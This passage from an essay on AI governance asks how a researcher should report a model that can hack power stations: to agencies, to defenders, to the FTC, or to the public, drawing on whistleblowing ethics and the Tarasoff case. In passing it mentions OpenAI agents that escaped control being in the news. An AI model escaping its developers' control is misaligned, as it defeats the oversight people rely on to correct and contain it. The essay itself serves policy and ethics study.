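A report can also reach a foreign state without anyone deciding to share it. In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on US federal employees, disclosed that hackers had broken in. They had used a contractor's login and didn't need an insider like Klaus Fuchs, who gave Soviet intelligence secrets from the atomic project. The hackers copied background checks on 21.5 million people, many of whom had listed their relatives, foreign contacts and past drug use to get a security clearance, and took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. American officials suspected China.

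The agency's inspector general had been reporting security weaknesses through official channels for years, and in November 2014 recommended that the agency consider shutting down systems without a valid security authorisation. By then the hackers had already copied the background checks. An office that collected the most alarming findings from every AI company would also be an obvious target. However, one badly defended agency doesn't show that others would fail to protect an AI report, and American government security may have improved since 2015.

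How much a thief would gain depends on what the report contains. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should tell similar institutes in other countries. Its criteria include whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or misuse existing ones. It classes testing standards and definitions of an AI incident as safe to share by default, and recommends a case-by-case decision for forecasts and detailed testing methods. It recommends that, by default, the institutes not share model weights, reports of break-ins at AI companies, or pre-release test results with the whole network of institutes.

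The power-station finding is a test result from before release, so Thurnherr would keep it out of the network but might allow the institutes to share it with a trusted ally. This caution makes sense because leaked results can point a rival towards research it wouldn't otherwise have considered promising, and instructions for getting a model to show a dangerous ability can help someone misuse it. But if other countries' power stations run the same software, those countries would hear about the flaws late or not at all.

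The researcher can reduce this risk by writing two documents. The first would state what the model can do, how confident the testers are, and what protection is urgent. The second would contain the prompts and methods, and would go only to the few people who need to repeat the test. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict companies' reports on internal models to staff who need them, but LawAI finds no confidentiality requirement for employees' reports to the attorney general. The researcher would be wise to ask how an office stores its reports before sending it the second document.

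### Sending it to defenders first

Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities (those useful for both defence and attack), the early-warning system described at the start, would give reports like this one a planned route. Employees, outside researchers and companies could send evidence to the government coordinator, which would pass important reports to groups of "defender" agencies. Each group would have a lead agency for its kind of danger.

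The practice of reporting privately first comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and publishes later. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, so that the maker can't ignore them. Setting a deadline for an AI capability is harder, because engineers can fix a single flaw in that time, but nobody can patch every power station against a model that keeps finding new flaws. Without a deadline, though, defenders face no pressure to start.

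The proposal wouldn't keep reports away from agencies that might exploit them, because it counts any agency that receives reports and acts on them as a "defender", whatever else the agency does. The NSA, which already has a central role in the June 2026 review order, could therefore be a defender despite its interest in hacking. The government already has a process for handling such conflicts when it finds a software flaw. Under a charter published in 2017, several agencies weigh whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying, and the NSA provides the secretariat. The NSA can therefore learn of a flaw, argue for keeping it secret and help run the process that decides.

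Limits on how agencies may use a report would help more than a list of recipients. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had such limits. It let companies send data about cyber threats to a civilian department, which had to share it automatically with agencies including the Pentagon, but it barred regulators from using the data against a company's lawful activities. A researcher reporting a dangerous but lawful model would want nearly the opposite, with regulators free to act on the report and the military barred from using it for attacks. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) announced a plan to let AI companies share more information about security threats, which gives Congress a chance to reconsider which agencies may use that information and how.

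Even a strict rule would be hard to enforce inside secret agencies, and officials who learn that a model can break into power stations can't forget it. Telling defenders about the flaws without giving them the model would be safer. If the company agreed, the researcher could report each flaw to the software's maker, who could fix it without knowing how the company had found it. That would protect the power stations in the short term, but nobody would learn from it that a model could soon find more flaws.

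### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A civilian regulator can act on AI safety without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI violated consumer protection law. The subpoenas the FTC confirmed in October sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

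The FTC is using its ordinary power over unfair and deceptive practices. This suits an insider worried about a race, because the agency has no use for a hacking model and its orders apply to American companies whatever China does. It still has some connection to the race, because its chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

No public account of the inquiry mentions a report from an insider. The FTC started the inquiry in the summer, before Jacob Coxon resigned. It may not have needed a tip, since OpenAI's escaped agents were in the news at the time. An employee could still have written to the agency in confidence, and neither the employee nor the agency would have much reason to disclose it.

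The inquiry had produced no public findings by early December, so it is too early to say whether it has made anyone safer. It does suggest that the researcher's report to the FTC should show that the company tells customers its safeguards work when its own tests show that they don't. The agency has power over a company that does this, but it may have no power over a model just because the model can break into power stations.

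## When telling officials fulfils an insider's duty

An employee who sends a warning to a state attorney general and hears nothing for months may wonder whether they have done enough. The simple view is that they have, and the argument for it is short:

1. An insider who knows of a grave danger must warn those who are able to prevent the harm.
2. The government is able to prevent it and has the authority to do so.
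3. So telling the government is enough.

For most dangers this works well. Someone who smells gas in the street and calls the gas company doesn't also have to write to the newspapers. But other people may be able to prevent the harm too. The companies that run the power stations, for example, could patch their software without waiting for an order. So the conclusion follows only if an insider who has warned one party that could prevent the harm owes nothing to the others.

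### Does an insider have to warn anyone?

Whistleblowers often suffer badly for speaking up. Eric Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, lists demotion, bullying, dismissal and prison, and asks whether whistleblowing is therefore supererogatory, meaning good but more than duty requires. Reporting confidentially is usually less risky for the insider than going public, partly because the law protects it better. It is therefore easier to accept that an insider has a duty to write to an agency than a duty to hold a press conference.

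This only partly supports the simple view. An insider gives up little by sending a confidential report, so they have little excuse for not sending one, but that doesn't show that sending one fulfils their duty.

### Able, authorized and willing

An elected government has more right than any employee to decide what happens to a dangerous model. But an insider can only tell a particular office, and the office with the expertise to understand the report may not have the authority to act on it. The NSA, for example, could easily understand the researcher's report, but it doesn't regulate AI companies. If the report stays with an office that can't act on it, the researcher has only technically told the government.

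The simple view also overlooks whether a government is willing to restrict a model. A government that could do so may decide to use the model instead. This is a serious worry with a model that can break into power stations, but hardly one with a gas leak, which no official wants.

### How much effort, and for whom?

The researcher much more plausibly has a duty to make a reasonable effort than a duty to secure a result. If they pick a suitable office, give it the evidence and admit what they don't know, they can have done their duty even if the power later fails. A duty to secure a result would bind them until every power station was safe. Nobody could meet that duty, because a researcher can't make officials act, and everyone who gave good advice to people who ignored it would have failed in their duty.

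However, a reasonable effort may take more than one letter. Imagine someone who sees a house on fire, calls the fire brigade and hears that its only engine has broken down. The call was a reasonable effort until then, but now they should at least bang on the door, even though they don't have to put the fire out themselves.

Whether telling officials fulfils the duty also depends on whom the insider owes it to. A duty owed only to the state ends once the state has the information, because the state may then do as it likes. But if the insider owes the duty to the people at risk, telling officials is a way of protecting those people, and it may not work. Those who hold the simple view treat a duty to the people at risk as though it were a duty to the state.

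### The therapists who told the police

The outcome of a famous American case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), depended on this difference. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric patient, killed Tatiana Tarasoff on 27 October 1969, and her parents sued. The Supreme Court of California had to decide whether they would have a case if their allegations were true.

By their account, Poddar had told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be observed in a mental hospital. Moore told two campus police officers and then wrote to their chief, asking for help. Officers took Poddar into custody, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay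 away from Tarasoff.

Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ruled out any attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and killed her shortly after she returned.

The court rejected the simple view that Moore had done enough by warning the people who could detain Poddar. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. Reasonable care could mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking some other step. Because the therapists knew that Poddar was free and dangerous, the parents could argue that the therapists should have warned Tarasoff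 as well. The court decided only that the parents could bring the claim, not that the therapists were liable.

The therapist's duty was still only to take reasonable care, since the court accepted that a therapist can judge carefully and be wrong. The court also avoided deciding whether Moore had to overcome Powelson's opposition to confining Poddar, which it said would be "a rather onerous duty". An insider whose manager overrules a safety finding is in much the same position as Moore.

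The police who received the warning had no legal duty to pass it on, though the people who gave it might have to pay damages. The common law has traditionally imposed no duty to warn people about what someone else might do to them, unless the person with the information has a special relationship with the potential attacker or victim. A therapist has such a relationship with a patient, but the officers had none with Poddar or Tarasoff.

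Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but doubted that the therapists should have had to do more than notify the police. He thought they could still raise that point in their defence.

The state legislature later gave therapists a clearer rule. The California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) recounts that under a 1985 law, a therapist fulfilled the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim *and* a law enforcement agency. The California Legislature's *AB 733* (2006) reworded this as a protection, so that nobody can win damages from a therapist who has done both. A therapist who tells only the police doesn't get that protection. The statute is also narrower than the court's rule because, according to the text in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), it applies only if the patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable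 victim.

Another amendment renamed the "duty to warn and protect" a "duty to protect". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* includes the legislature's statement that this changed only the name. The shorter name fits the idea better, because a warning is only one way of protecting someone. A therapist who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous may do better to try something else.

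### Where the comparison with AI fails

Tarasoff was one person, and a phone call warning her parents would not have taught anyone else how to kill her. The researcher's model threatens everyone who depends on electricity, and a warning that reaches all of them also reaches attackers and foreign governments. The power companies are the closest equivalent to Tarasoff, because the researcher can identify them and they can take precautions. If the danger is that people will lose control of AI, there is no such group. People who learn of that danger can vote, but they can't avoid it as Tarasoff might have avoided Poddar.

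False alarms about AI also do more harm. The court thought that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that others might save. A needless warning about Poddar would have invaded his privacy and perhaps ruined his treatment, but one that a rival is about to build a dangerous model could help start a race. The court's reasoning therefore doesn't apply to that kind of report.

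Other differences make it harder for an AI insider to justify telling only officials. Unlike the campus police, who had no use for Poddar, a government may well have a use for the model. The researcher also works for the company that built the model and may have helped to improve it, whereas Moore hadn't made Poddar dangerous.

A court can't settle a moral question, and the judges in *Tarasoff* wrote that legal duties are "not discoverable facts of nature". But the police in that case were nearby, had no motive to misuse the warning and had already detained the man once. If it wasn't clear that telling them was enough, it is hard to see why telling an agency about an AI model should always be enough.

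### De George on preventing harm

Philosophers disagree about why anyone has a duty to blow the whistle. The business ethicist Richard De George bases the duty on preventing harm. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes De George's rule of thumb for engineers who know that a product is unsafe. They *may* go public if the product will do serious harm and they have told their superiors, then tried every channel in the company, including the board of directors. They *must* go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

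If officials ignore the researcher's report, De George would let the researcher go public, provided they had already raised the concern with the board. He would rarely require it, because insiders rarely have strong evidence that publicity will work. The public warnings of September 2026 were followed by a voluntary accord but no federal limit on the speed of training.

De George was writing about going public, but his reasoning also seems to apply to confidential reports. If a researcher has good reason to expect officials to respond to a report by speeding up, the report probably won't prevent the harm, so the researcher has no duty to send it. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* restates De George's last condition so that disclosure must probably prevent the harm "at reasonable cost (all things considered)". A faster race would presumably be one of the costs. On this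 account, the risk of misuse weakens the claim that an insider has to warn the government.

De George's account is weakest where it requires strong evidence that a warning will succeed. If a public warning had a one-in-ten chance of preventing a power cut that would kill thousands of people, and would do the researcher very little harm, the researcher would clearly have a duty to give it. Requiring only that the warning would "probably" succeed is a lower standard, but a one-in-ten chance would not meet it either, so the researcher could still stay silent.

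### Davis on complicity

Michael Davis thinks that De George's kind of theory fits real whistleblowers badly. One of his cases is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to a presidential commission after the Challenger space shuttle had exploded, too late to prevent the disaster. Davis would derive the obligation "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", as quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains that on his account, employees must speak out if they believe their company is doing something seriously wrong and their own work will contribute to it unless they publicly reveal what they know.

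On this account, a report that officials ignore does little to fulfil the researcher's duty. If the researcher goes back to testing the model and the company uses the results to improve it, the researcher is still contributing to its development. They must either tell the public or stop doing the work. If officials take over the model to attack foreign power stations and the researcher moves with it to a government laboratory, the researcher may also become complicit in the attacks.

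Davis is right that a person can't end their responsibility for a project by writing a letter and then carrying on as before. But resigning also ends their contribution, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Davis's account doesn't cover people who have already left. The account seems to let the researcher resign, say nothing and leave the power stations undefended. Security officers prevented Joseph Rotblat from telling colleagues why he left the Manhattan Project, but the researcher wouldn't have that excuse. Someone who knows that a bridge is about to collapse should tell somebody, even if they had no part in building it.

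### Ceva and Bocchiola on reporting as part of the job

*Theories of whistleblowing*, by Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola (2019), divides the theories into two families. "Extrema ratio" views treat whistleblowing as a last resort, an extraordinary act of individual conscience. "Deontic" views treat it as an ordinary duty of an organisation's members, who must answer to one another so that the organisation can correct itself. Ceva and Bocchiola think the two are most useful together.

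If reporting is an ordinary part of the job, an insider who sends a good report to the right office may have fulfilled their duty. The official who receives it is then responsible for what happens next. If the official suppresses it or gives it to people who want to use the model for attacks, a colleague who notices should speak up. This seems fair because it spreads the responsibility instead of leaving it all with the insider.

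An AI company and a government agency don't belong to the same organisation, so the researcher may never learn who read the report, and the agency's staff may feel they owe nothing to an employee of a private company. Once self-correction has failed, the researcher has to decide whether anything short of going public is left to try.

### If the report becomes a state secret

After officials classify a report or take over the research, an insider who speaks publicly may be disclosing a government's secret as well as a company's. Candice Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, argues that leaking classified information is normally wrong in a democracy because it overrides the citizens' collective decision about who holds which powers, including the power to keep secrets. She calls this "political vigilantism".

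Delmas still thinks a leak can be justified, and she offers three conditions as guidelines. The secret should concern serious government wrongdoing, or a programme the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should generally try lawful routes first, unless these would be useless or counterproductive. The leaker should also limit the harm by editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully.

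Delmas uses the case of Thomas Drake, an NSA employee who objected to the agency's domestic surveillance, to show how lawful routes can fail. Drake complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress. Four years later he gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. The government charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, dropped those charges just before the trial, and accepted a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. Delmas argues that Edward Snowden, who later leaked documents about NSA surveillance, had good reason to expect that official channels would fail him too.

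If officials ignored the researcher's report, they may have done nothing wrong, but the public might still need to know that nobody was protecting the power stations. If officials used the report to start a secret programme of attacks on foreign power stations, Delmas's conditions would apply more easily, because a programme can be lawful and still deserve public debate. In both cases, the researcher could reveal the danger under the duty to limit harm, but not the prompts that make the model attack.

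The political theorist Rahul Sagar sets a stricter standard in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He worries that leakers see only part of the picture and that nobody elected them. He wants clear and convincing evidence that officials have abused their authority, and he wants leakers to give their names so that others can judge their motives. Officials who read the researcher's report and decide to do nothing may be foolish without abusing their authority. Sagar would probably tell the researcher to go no further than telling officials, unless those officials had lied to Congress about what the report contained.

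Boot (2019), in *Obligatory whistleblowing*, asks when civil servants *must* disclose wrongdoing by their government and, like Davis, bases the obligation on complicity. His argument wouldn't cover an employee of a private AI company, but it might if the government nationalized the company and kept the employee on. A confidential report that led to nationalization could therefore give its author more demanding duties.

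### Answering for what officials choose

Suppose the researcher sends the report to a cybersecurity agency, and a spy agency gets hold of it and uses it to break into a foreign power station. The researcher might say that only the spies are responsible, because they chose freely to do it.

This defence assumes that other people's free choices remove all responsibility. If that were true, the researcher would never have had to warn anyone about criminals who might misuse the model, because those criminals would be choosing freely too.

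*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises a more careful test from two philosophers. People are not complicit in someone else's wrong if they didn't contribute to it, didn't know they were contributing, or didn't know it was wrong. If they knew all this but had no choice, they are complicit but not to blame. Otherwise their share of the blame depends on how much they contributed, how voluntarily they did so, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

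Researchers who foresee the misuse are more responsible for it than those who don't, because they can't plead ignorance, but foresight alone doesn't make them as responsible as the spies. Someone who expects a spy agency to see the report, and so includes the software flaws but leaves out the prompts, contributes little to an attack and doesn't share its purpose. Someone who sends the spies working prompts in the hope of a contract contributes much more and comes close to sharing that purpose. Paul Harteck was closer to the second case, since he offered the German army a nuclear explosive partly to get research money.

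Some blame for complicity may also be worth accepting. If the report helps engineers protect a hundred power stations at home, and helps spies enter one abroad that they would probably have entered anyway, the researcher was surely right to send it. What would have happened without the report matters, but it is also an easy excuse, because each of a hundred employees could tell themselves that the government would have learned about the model from somebody else.

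### When the government is a competitor

In a race between states, the researcher's own government is a competitor. The simple view relies on that government's authority, but some of the people at risk live in other countries and have no say in who runs it. If the researcher owes a warning to everyone in danger, they are owed one too.

Loyalty to one's country creates less of a conflict than it first appears. Delmas cites the philosopher Stephen Nathanson, who describes patriotism as special affection for one's country, identification with it, concern for its well-being, and willingness to sacrifice for its good. Such a patriot might break the law, and might harm their country despite meaning well. Patriotism of this kind doesn't require an insider to help their government win a race that endangers the country. It does give them a strong reason not to take the prompts to a foreign embassy,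 since the rival state could misuse them too, and the victims would probably be the insider's neighbours.

The researcher can still help people abroad by asking their government to share the warning, or by reporting the flaws to the software's makers, whose patches would protect power stations in every country that uses the software. If officials refuse to share the warning, telling them hasn't protected the people abroad, but the researcher may still have done everything anyone could reasonably ask.

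The balance is different under an authoritarian government, which Delmas thinks has a weak claim, if any, to its subjects' respect for the boundaries of its power. A researcher in Beijing would therefore have less moral reason to stop at an official report than one in San Francisco, but would risk much more by going further. Taking that risk seems admirable, though it seems wrong to demand it of anyone.

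### When there is nobody to trust

An insider might also conclude that every possible recipient is unsuitable if, for example, the attorney general's office has poor security, the intelligence agencies want the model, and the legislators talk to the press. On De George's account, the duty to report may then lapse because no report is likely to help.

The researcher would still have other ways to act on a duty to protect people. They could press the company for stronger safeguards, take the finding to its board, or refuse to do any more work on the model. If the danger is a year away, they could also wait for a better recipient for the warning, but not if the company plans to release the model within days.

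The researcher should still be suspicious of this conclusion, because distrusting everyone is an easy excuse for avoiding a frightening step. Telling an imperfect office can be better than telling nobody. A short report that describes the danger but leaves out the methods gives a careless or ambitious official much less to misuse, although the official still learns that the model is powerful.

### Should the insider stop at the report?

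The best reason to stop after telling officials is that officials in a democracy answer to voters and may know things the researcher doesn't. A rival may already have a similar model, engineers may already be writing patches, or publicity might wreck a negotiation with another government. The researcher is an expert on one model but perhaps not on anything else that matters to the decision. If they publish and turn out to be wrong, they can't take the warning back, and one mistaken person can undo the restraint of many colleagues.

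Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether officials have ignored a report, because good defensive work would often be secret. An agency that was warning power companies might say as little in public as one that had done nothing. The therapists in *Tarasoff* knew that Poddar was free, but the researcher may have no idea what has happened since they sent the report.

The case for going further also starts from democracy. The authority to decide belongs to the officials whom the law makes responsible, and ultimately to voters, not to whoever receives the warning. President Truman never saw Leo Szilard's petition, so nobody could say he had considered and refused it. Voters and legislators can't correct a decision they don't know about. Officials also make mistakes, and secrecy leaves fewer people to catch them. If the researcher's finding is wrong, publishing it would at least let other experts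 point out the error.

The officials' authority deserves much more weight once they have used it. Suppose an agency checks the finding and warns the power companies in confidence. It then tells the researcher that it won't block the model, because anyone can already download an equally dangerous foreign one. Even if the researcher still thinks the release is reckless, they have done enough, because competent people with the authority to decide have heard the evidence, given a reason, and protected those most directly at risk. The researcher can still campaign for stricter laws, as any citizen can, without revealing the finding.

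Now suppose the researcher gets only an automatic receipt. Six weeks later the company sets a release date, and engineers at two power companies say they have heard nothing. Officials have made no decision for the researcher to respect, so the researcher should write to a second office and to a legislator, and tell the power companies that they need to prepare. If the release is days away and still nobody has acted, a public warning that leaves out the methods seems justified. If the researcher also has good reason to think the warning would delay the release, giving it is probably a duty.

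The case is harder if an agency responds to the report by using the model to find flaws in foreign power stations, which it keeps secret so that it can exploit them later. Power stations at home run the same software, so they stay vulnerable too. An elected government may lawfully decide to spy on other countries, and a researcher who published the list of targets would be overriding that decision and putting people in danger. But the people who depend on the power stations at home are in Tarasoff's position, because nobody has warned them of a danger the authorities know about. The researcher can take this narrower complaint to legislators who have access to classified material, without mentioning the targets to anyone else. If the legislators did nothing, Delmas might allow a public warning, while Sagar would first want proof that the agency had abused its authority. The danger at home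 makes Delmas's answer more convincing, provided that the researcher could warn people without revealing the flaws.

Suppose a researcher reports to officials that a foreign company is three months away from building a similar model. The evidence is gossip from a conference, and the officials don't reply. The researcher shouldn't go public. The gossip wouldn't convince an impartial observer, the government probably has better sources, and an alarming guess about a rival can speed up a race, as the American missile estimates of the late 1950s did. The report to officials was enough to fulfil the researcher's duty, and even that may have gone too far.
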